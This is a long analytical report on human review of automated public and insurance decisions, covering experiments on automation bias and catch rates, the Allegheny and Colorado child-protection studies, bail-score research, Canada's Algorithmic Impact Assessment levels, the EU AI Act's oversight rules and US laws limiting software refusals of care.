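The EU has not amended Article 22 but is considering it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to it in the Digital Omnibus, a package that revises several data laws. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban on solely automated decisions. National governments also had doubts. In April 2026 the country chairing their negotiations offered a compromise that keeps the ban and its limited exceptions, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026).

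The governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Talks can begin only once the European Parliament has adopted its own, and it still has more than 1,000 proposed amendments to consider, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026). Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the Parliament's position is due in February.

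The April compromise could weaken review even with the ban in place. It clarifies that a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. An insurer could then more easily let software refuse an application that a clerk could have handled. The customer could still ask for human review, but only after the refusal. The change would affect welfare agencies less, because they generally act under legislation rather than a contract with the claimant.

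### Four invented reviewers

Suppose a benefits officer's screen shows only a name, a risk score of 0.81 and two buttons marked "confirm" and "clear". She can clear anyone but has no reason to choose one person over another. Even if she knows that only 14% of her agency's flags are correct, she can't tell which ones. She could clear everyone, but that would be the same as switching the system off. Because she never examines a case, this isn't human review, and a regulator could still treat her decisions as solely automated.

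Another officer sees the whole file but has a quota of 60 files in a working day of seven and a half hours. Reading a file properly takes 15 minutes and glancing at one takes three. She can read 22 properly if she glances at the other 38, but the agency's records will show 60 reviews, including the 38 token ones. She might choose the 22 well, for example by reading the files of people who would lose the most. A quota on results would be worse, because it would give her a reason to confirm scores she believed were wrong. Staff using nH Predict allegedly faced such a target.

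The officer who decides first and sees the score afterwards is the most independent of the four. The EDPS mentions radiology, where some hospitals encourage doctors to judge a scan before seeing the software's result. But if the agency sends her only flagged files, she knows the software's result before she opens them. AP suggests mixing in randomly chosen people whom the algorithm did not select. The agency should also record her first answer and send disagreements to a colleague, or she may change her answer to match the score. This kind of review is expensive because she has to assess every case in full, so the software saves her no time. It would also defeat the purpose of a sepsis alert, which is to make a nurse check a patient she might otherwise have overlooked.

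The last officer agrees with the software 99% of the time, which does not by itself show rubber-stamping. If the software is right 99% of the time, an officer who never makes a mistake would agree with it just as often.

### Why the agreement rate can't settle it

Suppose the software makes 10,000 yes-or-no recommendations and 100 of them are wrong. The table shows how four officers might handle them. The careless officer overrides recommendations at random.

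| Officer | Agreement rate | Errors corrected | Correct outputs overturned | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 99% | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Middling | 99% | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Careless | 99% | 1 | 99 | 198 |
| Signs everything | 100% | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The first three officers have the same agreement rate, but one removes every error, one leaves as many errors as the software made, and one nearly doubles the number. The officer who signs everything does less damage than the careless one, even though the careless officer appears to be exercising judgement.

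The missing number is the catch rate, the share of the software's wrong outputs that a reviewer corrects. Let e be the software's error rate, o the share of its outputs that the reviewer overrides and c her catch rate. She corrects e × c of the outputs. Her other overrides, o − (e × c), turn correct outputs into wrong ones. Adding these to the errors she missed gives

final error rate = e + o − 2 × e × c

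The agreement rate gives only o. With e and o both at 1%, the final error rate could be anything from 0 to 2%, depending on c. Under the formula, review reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. An agency might accept a lower share if wrongly accusing someone is much worse than missing a fraud, because a mistaken override in the claimant's favour then does comparatively little harm.

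A very high agreement rate becomes informative if the software's error rate is known from another source. If the software is wrong in 10% of cases and reviewers override it in 1%, they correct at most a tenth of its errors.

AP treats the override rate as a starting point for further investigation and suggests a more direct test, in which the organisation inserts wrong outputs and checks whether reviewers notice them. The EDPS describes similar software already used in airport security, which adds images of fictional threats to luggage X-rays at unpredictable moments and immediately tells the screener whether she caught or missed them. If an agency planted 50 errors and an officer caught five, or 10%, her true catch rate would probably lie between 3% and 22%, allowing for chance, which is precise enough to show that something is wrong.

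Planted errors have to resemble real ones, or the test will mostly measure how well reviewers spot obvious fakes. The agency must also remove them before they affect a claimant. AP warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm openly, but it could also make them too quick to override it. An officer who knows about the planted errors could catch all 50 by overriding every file, so the agency should also count how many correct outputs she overturns.

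## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

Rules that require human review generally assume that reviewers can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, compared that assumption with research on how people use algorithms. He collected 41 documents from around the world, including laws, bills, official guidance and the manuals of American risk assessment tools. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

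Green concludes that people can't reliably do what these documents require. Bans on solely automated decisions encourage token review. Officials with real discretion often reject good advice and follow bad advice. Attempts to make review meaningful have also had disappointing results. In experiments, explanations made some people trust wrong recommendations more, and training reduced automation bias without eliminating it. London police officers who checked live facial recognition matches judged them correct three times as often as they were.

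Green also thinks that requiring human review can do harm if the review doesn't work, because the requirement makes a flawed algorithm look safe enough to adopt and lets managers blame a caseworker when something goes wrong. He wants agencies to justify the algorithm itself before they use it.

His main explanation for poor review is that agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions. This is persuasive for forecasts. A probation officer who predicts rearrest less well than a model is unlikely to know which of its predictions will be wrong. But it is much less persuasive for errors of fact, since the same officer can easily see when the model has counted another man's convictions.

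### Laboratory experiments

Most laboratory experiments have tested forecasting. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) paid 554 members of the public to predict whether American defendants would miss court or be rearrested before trial. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants whom judges had released, so the researchers knew what each defendant later did. Some participants, chosen at random, also saw a risk score about as accurate as the ones American courts use.

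The researchers counted a false positive whenever a participant put the risk above 50% for a defendant who then caused no trouble. The false positive rate was 17.7% for participants who didn't see the score and 14.8% for those who did, and would have been 10.1% for the score alone. Seeing the score therefore helped, but participants would have done better to copy it. Only 24% of those who saw it predicted risk more accurately than the score did.

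Green and Chen measured how far the score moved people's predictions:

influence = (prediction with the score − prediction without it) / (score − prediction without it)

A score's influence is how far people move toward it, as a share of the gap between the score and their unaided prediction. If people put a defendant's risk at 40% unaided and 52% after seeing a score of 60%, they have moved 12 of the 20 points, so the influence is 0.6. The average was 0.61, which means participants gave the score more weight than their own judgement. When the score was higher than the unaided prediction, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. Participants couldn't tell how accurate the score was for the 25 defendants they had seen, and the most confident participants tended to make the worst predictions.

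These participants had the same five facts as the algorithm, plus each defendant's race and gender. They couldn't open a case file or phone an employer. The experiment is good evidence that people rarely improve on a forecast made from the same information, but it provides little evidence about whether an official with a full file would notice a mistake in the forecast.

Reviewers can also concentrate on the wrong cases. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. If reviewers adjusted 30% of slightly wrong outputs but only 10% of badly wrong ones, their records would show plenty of overrides, but the people affected by the worst errors would be the least likely to have them corrected.

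In 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published an experiment in which about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made simulated hiring and lending decisions with advice from an algorithm. The professionals were as likely to follow an algorithm that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair algorithm were less biased by gender but still reflected the professionals' own prejudices.

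A likely reason is that discrimination can be seen only by comparing many cases, as with the Swedish benefits model, and banking experience doesn't give a reviewer that comparison.

Scores may also lead people to focus on reducing risk at the expense of other goals. Green and Chen (2020) examined this effect in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*. According to Green, this and similar experiments suggest that it occurs among judges and law students as well as the public. For example, a judge who would have released a father so that he could keep his job might detain him after a score draws attention to the risk. Checking the score's accuracy wouldn't reveal this effect, because it can occur even when the score is correct.

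### The faulty scores in Allegheny County

The best evidence that reviewers can catch errors comes from a fault in a child-protection system. A hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, receives about 15,000 calls a year about children who may be at risk, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). A call worker decides whether to send an investigator to the family.

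In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives most of these calls a score from 1 to 20. It uses public records to estimate how likely each child is to be removed from home or reported again, and the worker sees the highest score for the family. If any child scores at least 18 for removal, the screen labels the investigation "mandatory". The worker can still decline to investigate, but needs a supervisor's approval.

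For some time after the launch, a fault caused some database queries to return zero instead of the true figure, so a family with several earlier reports could look as if it had none. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores workers saw. They studied 11,802 referrals, leaving out those in which the worker had no choice.

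| What the worker saw | Share sent for investigation |
|---|---|
| A score of 11–15 that should have been higher | Almost 60% |
| A score of 11–15 that was correct or too high | About 30% |
| A "mandatory" label, right or wrong | 66% |
| A "mandatory" label that was wrong | 57% |

Workers were good at spotting families whose risk the tool had understated. Among families that should have had the mandatory label, the share investigated hardly depended on the score shown, even when that score was more than 12 points too low. The workers seem to have been right to worry. When they sent an investigator despite an understated score of 11–15, the family was accepted for services more than half the time, compared with 15% for other investigated families with scores in that range.

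Workers corrected overstated risk much less well. They declined to investigate 43% of the families who had the mandatory label by mistake, compared with 34% of all families with the label, so a wrong label made them only somewhat more likely to decline. The 43% doesn't measure exactly how often they caught the error, since a worrying phone call can justify a visit even when the score is wrong. Workers may have let overstated risk stand partly out of caution, because missing an abused child is far worse than making an unnecessary visit. Having to ask a supervisor also made it harder to decline.

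No agency could ethically show its staff false scores about real children as an experiment, but the fault did this by accident to trained workers making real decisions. Comparing families with the same displayed score helps show whether workers simply followed the score, because if they had, they would have treated those families alike.

The workers paid some attention to the tool. About 45% of calls led to an investigation both before and after its launch, but the share rose from 58% to 71% for families whose correct score called for the mandatory label.

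The fault was systematic, however. It replaced entries in families' records with zeros, but workers could still see the true entries in the county's database. They may have investigated because of what they read there, without noticing that the score was wrong. Investigating helps a child in danger either way, but the study can't show that workers would catch an error that the file didn't reveal.

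The recalculated scores are also only what the model would have produced from correct data, not a measure of each child's actual risk, so a worker who agreed with them could be repeating the model's biases. Some of them used records that had changed after the call, for example because someone had identified a different adult as the suspected abuser. An investigation could lead to such a change. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes affected the scores less than the fault did.

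The workers probably succeeded because they still had the original records and had learned to assess families before the tool existed. Someone hired later might never learn to read the records without a score beside them.

The workers may also have corrected some of the model's biases. A later study of the county by Cheng and others, cited by Lee and colleagues, found a 20% gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children under the algorithm alone, and a 9% gap when workers made the decisions.

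### A randomised trial in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tested a similar tool in a large Colorado county. The trial covered 4,681 children reported to the child-protection agency between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report and decided whether to investigate. For about half of the families, chosen at random, the teams could also see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child would enter foster care within two years. The score used the family's history but not the new allegation.

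The researchers then followed the children through hospital records. Access to the score reduced injury-related admissions by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children. If the score had no real effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive. An index of six hospital measures of harm also improved, by 0.05 standard deviations, and chance would produce a change at least that large just under 5% of the time. The agency did not carry out more investigations, so the benefit probably came from better choices about which cases to investigate.

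The teams investigated high-scoring children at about the same rate as before, so they didn't achieve this by following the scores. Their meeting notes suggest that seeing the score led them to pay more attention to what it left out, such as recent changes in the family. A child with a long history may score 19 even though the latest call describes nothing that legally counts as abuse. Another child may score 2 because there are no earlier reports, even though the current one is of sexual assault.

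When teams could not see the score, low-scoring Black children were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other low-scoring children. The gap roughly disappeared when teams could see the score. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had just over 20 children, so the size of the change is very uncertain.

This trial tested whether a score helps experts and did not measure how many wrong scores they caught. It also could not legally include a group in which the algorithm decided alone, so Grimon and Mills simulated one and concluded that the teams would probably have done better than the algorithm. Even if the simulation is wrong, the trial weakens the claim that people with discretion only make an algorithm's advice worse.

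### What judges do with risk scores

Results from courts are less encouraging. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), by Kosuke Imai and colleagues, analyses a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomly varied whether a judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, the nine-factor bail score. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the trial covered 1,891 cases, and decisions matched the score's recommendation 70% of the time when the judge could see it. But seeing the score made no significant difference to the rate of either kind of error.

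The trial could have missed a small effect. If about 30% of defendants in each half had later caused trouble, chance alone could easily create a gap of four percentage points. The trial also involved only one judge, as Grimon and Mills note, and another judge might have used the score differently.

Following the score more often would not have improved the judge's decisions in Dane County. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the judge's unaided decisions with the score's recommendations and found that the recommendations were wrong more often, partly because they included cash bail too often. In Green and Chen's experiment, by contrast, people would have done better by following the score.

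Kentucky's judges mostly rejected the advice of a risk assessment tool. A state law required them to consult it before deciding on bail from 2011, and Megan Stevenson studied the law's effects. Green and Chen report that the tool recommended immediate release without payment for 90% of defendants. The share released this way rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell back towards its earlier level.

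These overrides may have prevented crimes if the judges knew something important about the defendants they refused to release. But Lee and colleagues describe a study by Alex Albright in which Kentucky judges overrode the recommended default to impose harsher conditions more often on Black defendants than on comparable white ones. Stevenson had found no effect on racial disparities, so the evidence on this point is mixed.

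An override can also reflect a disagreement about values. In Virginia, Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that higher scores led judges to give longer sentences, but that judges were lenient towards young defendants with high scores. A judge may think a 19-year-old is less blameworthy because of his age, even if he is likely to reoffend. A researcher who counts only reoffending would record that leniency as a bad override. Virginia's judges also used the scores less over time, rather than growing more dependent on them.

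Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang compared how well 62 bail judges did when they overrode an algorithm. The judges received cases more or less at random, so differences in their results were unlikely to come from some having easier defendants. In the 2023 version of the study, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better.

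The researchers compared how the two groups made decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the successful judges were less likely to release people with aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The unsuccessful judges were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, which is a poor predictor of misconduct. Both groups considered information beyond the score, but only the successful judges chose relevant facts. This explanation is tentative because it is based on only 62 judges.

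### An experiment in college admissions

A newer field experiment tested whether experts change their decisions when a score changes for no good reason. Lee and colleagues worked with a selective American university on 19,545 applications for admission in 2022. They built two models that were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores to 73% of applicants. For each application, they randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw.

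Among applicants whose two scores differed, showing officers the higher one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. The officers also had essays and recommendation letters, and they didn't use the score as a cut-off.

This is only partly reassuring. About 4% of these applicants got in when officers saw the lower score. Allowing for chance, the true effect could be as large as about one percentage point, which would raise an applicant's chances by roughly a quarter. The two scores were also usually close, often one point apart on a ten-point scale. An official might ignore the difference between a 6 and a 7 but react strongly to a fraud score of 95.

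The experiment also can't show whether the officers caught errors, because there is no correct list of people to admit. The result would have been the same whether the officers never looked at the score or weighed it wisely.

### How low reliance and automation bias can coexist

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude in their 2026 review that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and that the evidence doesn't suggest judges rely on them too much. They describe a pooled analysis of 22 observational studies, which found small reductions in incarceration and reoffending, though more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. But Green draws on decades of research on automation bias, which shows people making mistakes by following machines even when they had the evidence to avoid them.

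Part of the explanation is that the two bodies of research measure different things. Studies of reliance usually measure how often people follow the algorithm across all cases, while automation bias concerns the cases where it is wrong. A judge who overrode 30% of recommendations at random wouldn't seem to rely on the algorithm too much, but on average she would leave 70% of its errors uncorrected.

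The type of task also matters. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that much of the research on automation bias involves diagnosis, where there is a fact to discover, such as whether an aircraft system has failed. People may stop looking for that fact once a machine gives an answer. Research on the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, mostly involves predicting what someone will do. Even good forecasts are often wrong, and people who see an algorithm make mistakes may stop trusting it.

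Face matching is closer to diagnosis than bail scoring is, because the person in the photo either is the suspect or isn't. So it is unsurprising that detectives deferred to matches while Kentucky judges ignored bail scores.

Studies cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that time pressure and complicated tasks may increase over-reliance on a machine's advice, and that people rely on it less when they must answer publicly for their decisions. A judge who could lose an election after releasing the wrong defendant has a strong reason to question advice to release him, while an insurance company doctor who has 300 refusals to sign, and whose name may never be known outside the company, has little reason to question any of them. Evidence from courts is therefore a poor guide to how insurance company doctors will behave.

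### What could raise the catch rate

Asking reviewers to decide before they see the score has the best laboratory support. In a second experiment, reported in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen gave 1,156 people bail cases and 732 people loan applications. They compared several ways of presenting a score, including showing an explanation and filling in the algorithm's answer in advance. In both settings, people predicted best when they recorded their own prediction first, then saw the score and could revise it. But they didn't learn, in any version, to rely on the score more when it was accurate than when it wasn't.

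The improvement was in forecasts made by members of the public, so it might not carry over to officials looking for errors in a file. The Colorado teams followed a similar order, hearing the full allegation before anyone looked up the score. But all the teams did this, so we can't tell from the trial how much it helped.

There is better evidence from real agencies that reviewers catch errors when they have information the algorithm lacks, but it is indirect. Workers in Allegheny County and Colorado could read records and allegations that the score left out or got wrong, and Angelova and her colleagues linked good overrides to the use of extra facts. None of these studies compared reviewers who had the information with similar reviewers who didn't. Extra information is also not always enough. The doctors who could recommend patients for the care-management programme had information the algorithm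 lacked, but they barely changed who enrolled.

The case for lighter caseloads rests mainly on research about time pressure. None of the field studies described here randomly gave some officials fewer cases and counted the errors they caught. In Colorado, social workers had only minutes for each report, but about five people discussed it. Disparities between groups of children fell more in larger teams. The county didn't assign team sizes at random, so this doesn't prove that team size made the difference, but an agency that can't give each reviewer more time could try putting several people on the hardest cases.

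Laboratory evidence conflicts on whether feedback helps. Immediately after each prediction, Green and Chen told some participants what the defendant or borrower had done, and these participants did not reliably predict better than people who worked without a score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think immediate feedback explains why members of the public did well in another experiment, since people did considerably worse in studies that gave no feedback.

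Feedback in real courts is slow. It is also one-sided, because when a defendant is detained, no one can find out whether the prediction of high risk was wrong. Feedback on errors of fact would be easier to give. For example, a benefits officer who accepts a fraud flag can learn within days that the claimant's bank has explained the suspicious payment. The field studies here did not test this kind of feedback.

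Planting known errors in reviewers' cases would measure how many they catch, and might also keep them alert. None of the field studies did this deliberately, though the fault in Allegheny County was the closest equivalent. An agency could plant the errors in copies of old files, so that the test wouldn't affect anyone's benefits or liberty.

A welfare agency could use the same files to compare working methods. Suppose it asks a randomly chosen half of its officers to record a judgement before they see the score, and spreads 100 planted errors across the officers in each half. If officers using the usual method catch 30 errors and those using the new one catch 50, the gap would in most cases be too large to be due to chance, and the agency would know that the change was worth making.

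## Laws that tie human review to the stakes

A law can specify which decisions a person must review, though it can't make the reviewer notice errors. Canada's federal government scores each automated system and requires a human decision above a certain score. The EU lists high-risk uses. Several American states let insurers' software approve treatment but require a clinician to make any refusal. From January 2027, Colorado will let people ask for a review after the decision.

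### Canada's four levels

Canadian federal departments must follow the Directive on Automated Decision-Making for any system they have developed, bought or significantly changed since April 2020. The government last amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. Departments had until 24 June 2026 to make older systems comply.

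Before launching a system, the department fills in a questionnaire about it. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* lists 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points in all. The system's share of those points determines its level. The point ranges below assume that the tool rounds to whole percentages.

| Level | Impact | Share of points | Points | Must a human take the final decision? |
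|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little to none | 0–25% | 0–43 | No |
| II | Moderate | 26–50% | 44–85 | No |
| III | High | 51–75% | 86–127 | Yes |
| IV | Very high | 76–100% | 128–169 | Yes |

At levels III and IV, the department must also build specific points of human involvement into the process before the final decision, according to the summary in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). The rule requires the same human review for decisions with very high impact (level IV) as for those with high impact (level III).

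Level IV does require more senior approval. Button's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, a guide from a firm that builds software for governments, explains that a department's deputy minister, its most senior civil servant, must authorise systems at levels II and III. Level IV systems need approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers. The ministers can stop a dangerous system from launching, but they won't review the individual cases it later gets wrong.

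### What the points measure

The questionnaire covers how a decision affects people's rights, health and income, how long the effects last and whether they are reversible. These are close to the dimensions of stakes set out earlier. But the questions about impact account for only 52 of the 169 points, fewer than the 55 for questions about data. The type of decision accounts for another 8.

A system with the worst possible answers on impact and decision type would therefore score 60 points, or 36%. If it scored nothing elsewhere, it would be at level II, and software could make the final decision. This case is extreme, because a system that can ruin someone's life will normally use personal data and score points for that too. But it shows that the score measures the risk of the whole project, which differs from what a person stands to lose.

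The rule for unknown answers is harder to defend. A department that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. Suppose a system would score 88 points if the department knew everything about it, but 4 of those points depend on whether the effects are reversible, and nobody has checked. The department enters the lowest answer and gets 84 points, which is 50% and level II. Not knowing how badly a decision can hurt people has removed the requirement for a human to take it. (On the questions about safeguards, the same rule works against the department, because a low score there earns no credit.)

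### How safeguards can remove the human

The department answers another 41 questions about what it has done to reduce the risks. They cover consultation, data quality, privacy and procedural fairness, such as keeping an audit trail and giving people a way to challenge decisions. The answers are worth up to 77 points. If the department gets at least 80% of those points, the tool lowers the risk score by 15%.

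The earlier system's 88 points out of 169 come to 52%, which puts it at level III. If the department scores 62 of the 77 points for safeguards, just over 80%, the risk score falls to 88 × 0.85 = 74.8 points. That is 44%, or level II, so a human no longer has to take the final decision. With 61 points for safeguards, the risk score would not be reduced, and a human would still have to take it.

The discount can have this effect on any system with 86 to 100 points, roughly the bottom third of level III. It can also move a system from level IV to level III, but that doesn't change who decides.

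One argument for the discount is that good data and thorough testing make errors less likely, so a reviewer has fewer to find. American courts reason similarly under *Mathews v. Eldridge* when they ask how much an extra safeguard would reduce the risk of a mistake. The discount also gives departments a reason to do work they might otherwise skip. At 15%, it is modest, and a system with more than 100 points still needs a human decision-maker however well the department prepares.

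Safeguards mostly change how often the system is wrong, but a person who wrongly loses their income still loses just as much. Some safeguards don't even reduce errors. Removing names from a dataset, for example, protects privacy but doesn't help a claimant whose employer typed the wrong salary. Because the consultation questions are worth only 10 of the 77 points, a department could pass the 80% mark without consulting anyone.

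The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat explains that carrying out the measures the directive requires at each level does not change the level, although the safeguards in the questionnaire can. The Secretariat could keep the incentive and avoid the worst result by letting the discount relax other requirements, while basing the requirement for a human decision on the impact questions alone.

### Which levels departments report

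Departments must publish their assessments. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada told a member of parliament that it had published seven by December 2023 (*CIMM*, 2023).

Three systems for benefits and pay fall below the level at which the directive requires direct human involvement in each decision. One of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives a machine-learning system that helps manage employment insurance work 30 points on an older version of the questionnaire, which puts it at level I. Officers recalculate a claim if the client asks about it, which helps only clients who suspect a mistake. A second Government of Canada assessment, of a system for reducing the employment insurance backlog, lists requirements that match level II. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* also puts a prototype assistant for clearing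 overdue pay cases at level II.

Three cases are too few to show how the impact levels are distributed overall, and the federal register of AI systems is little help. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed the register's 409 entries from 42 departments and agencies. The fields it describes include each system's purpose, developer and data sources, but not its impact level. Many of these systems probably don't need one, since 86% are for internal use and the directive covers only systems that make or support decisions about people. The paper also found that the register has little information about the discretion and training of the staff who work with these systems. When a human makes the final decision, the register doesn't show how long that person has to make it.

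### Who checks the Canadian scores

Each department scores its own system, and the Secretariat oversees compliance. Button is otherwise enthusiastic about the directive but lists the lack of independent verification and enforcement among its weaknesses. A department that wants to launch quickly and cheaply has a reason to prefer 85 points to 86. The main check on this is publication of the answers, which works only if someone outside government reads them closely enough to dispute them.

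The directive covers rules written by people as well as machine learning, provided that the system replaces or assists someone's judgement. It would probably cover a Canadian version of Robodebt, because Robodebt's averaging replaced an officer's judgement about what a person had earned in each fortnight. It does not cover simple calculations or criteria fixed in legislation, such as a minimum age.

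But the Government of Canada also excludes some institutions from the directive, including the armed forces and the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects tax and pays the Canada Child Benefit. In the Dutch childcare scandal, the tax authorities scored parents, so the directive does not bind the Canadian body most like them. National security systems are also excluded, although the government encourages departments to comply as far as they can.

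### The EU's list of high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes a system as high-risk if its purpose is on a list, rather than by scoring it. The list includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. It also includes systems for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. For policing, it includes tools that estimate someone's risk of offending, tools that estimate someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime, such as Spain's VioGén, and tools that assess the reliability of evidence.

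A developer can keep a system out of the category by showing that it does only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. This exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people. If it did, a city could have argued that a model like Amsterdam's Smart Check only did preparatory work for an investigator.

The Act's list leaves out home and motor insurance. For health insurance, "risk assessment and pricing" describes what happens when someone buys a policy, and doesn't clearly cover software that helps a private insurer decide whether to pay for another week in a nursing home. A wrong refusal might cost the patient far more than a wrong price, which might cost a few hundred euros. The Act's definition of AI also excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, so it probably wouldn't have covered Robodebt's averaging.

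Article 14 sets the main duties on human oversight. The developer must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The organisation using it must assign people who can do this. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* notes that these people need competence, training and authority, and that their employers must ensure they understand AI.

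These duties cover several of the conditions for strong review described earlier, but Article 14 doesn't require anyone to examine each case. An agency could meet it with a supervisor who watches the system and can intervene. A claimant who wants a person to decide their case has to rely on the GDPR's separate limits on fully automated decisions. The Act also sets no minimum time per case and doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch.

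The Act requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks", the system's autonomy and the context, but it doesn't specify what more is required when the stakes rise. It puts a model that flags small housing payments for checking in the same category as one that rates a woman's danger from her husband. The EDPS (2026) takes proportionality to mean that oversight must be more formal, robust and fail-safe where the risk to individuals is high, but can be lighter where it is low. An agency still has to work out what that means for its own staff.

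The EU's duties for uses on the list were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation has moved them to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament adopted its position on the change on 16 June 2026, according to the Council of the EU (2026).

National authorities will enforce the duties and can fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For police systems, the data protection authority will usually enforce them. Each government decides whether and how much its public bodies can be fined, so a benefits agency may face no fine, or a much smaller one than the company that sold it the software.

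### Two people for a face match

The Act sets a stricter rule for software that identifies people remotely, for example by matching a camera still against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the right competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it.

How much a second reviewer helps depends on why people confirm false matches. Suppose each reviewer confirms 60% of innocent lookalikes. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would confirm only 36%. But suppose half of the lookalikes resemble the suspect so closely that every reviewer confirms them, and each reviewer independently confirms 20% of the rest. Each still confirms 60% overall, but both would now confirm 52%. The second reviewer then prevents few wrongful arrests, because the resemblance that caused the software's false match and misled the first officer also misleads the second, as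 in Kimberlee Williams's case.

The two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. If a country allowed shops to use face matching against known thieves, a shop would need two people to confirm a match before asking a customer to leave, while a single police officer might be enough to confirm one before an arrest. The exception makes sense if an officer has seconds to decide whether to stop someone who may be carrying a bomb. It makes much less sense for a bank fraud committed weeks ago, when a colleague would have time to check the match.

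Police who search recorded footage face two other limits. They generally need authorisation from a court or an independent authority, though not for a first attempt to identify a suspect from objective facts linked to the crime. They also may not make a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the match. The second limit resembles Maryland's law and is weak in the same way if an officer's glance at the two photographs counts as something more than the match.

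### When a crime prediction is illegal

Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling them or assessing their personality. The ban doesn't apply when police use a system to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

An EU city that copied Chicago's list of people likely to be involved in shootings could well violate the ban. The list ranked hundreds of thousands of people by their history, and for most of them police had no particular shooting to investigate. VioGén starts from a woman's report that a particular man has attacked or threatened her, so it is more likely to be allowed as a high-risk system.

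Whether software supports an officer's assessment depends on which came first. An officer who has a witness statement and then consults a score is using the software to support an assessment, but one who starts with a score of 9 out of 10 and then looks for facts to justify it had no assessment for the software to support. The two files may look alike, so a police force that wanted to keep a banned tool could have someone write a paragraph about each person on the list. Regulators would have to check when officers recorded the facts and whether those facts concern a crime or only a person's address and old acquaintances.

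Violating the ban carries the Act's heaviest penalties, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for companies. The ban is also the Act's strictest treatment of high stakes, because it prohibits the score instead of requiring a person to review it.

### Software that may approve but not refuse

California took a simpler approach to health insurance with its Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120), which took effect in January 2025. Insurers can use software to review requests, but the software must not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may do that, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The software also can't base its result solely on group data. This rule would matter for a tool that predicts a patient's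 discharge date from the stays of similar patients.

This rule judges the stakes by whether the decision is an approval or a refusal, so no one has to score them. That is a reasonable guide in health insurance, where the errors that endanger patients are mostly refusals. Canada's immigration department has used a similar rule for visitor visas, where software can confirm that a routine applicant is eligible but can't refuse anyone. Medicare's WISeR pilot also requires a clinician for every refusal.

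Other states have followed California. Maryland's rules are similar, but some states' wording differs in important ways. Nebraska's law prohibits insurers from using AI as the sole basis for refusing care as medically unnecessary, so a doctor's brief look at the software's answer might satisfy it. In Arizona, a medical director must review each such refusal individually, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Texas goes furthest by barring automated systems from making an adverse determination "wholly or partly", which could rule out software that recommends a refusal for a doctor to sign.

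A Texas insurer could respond by sending the doctor the file without the software's reasons. This would make the doctor more independent of the software, as long as the insurer also mixed in some requests the software had approved.

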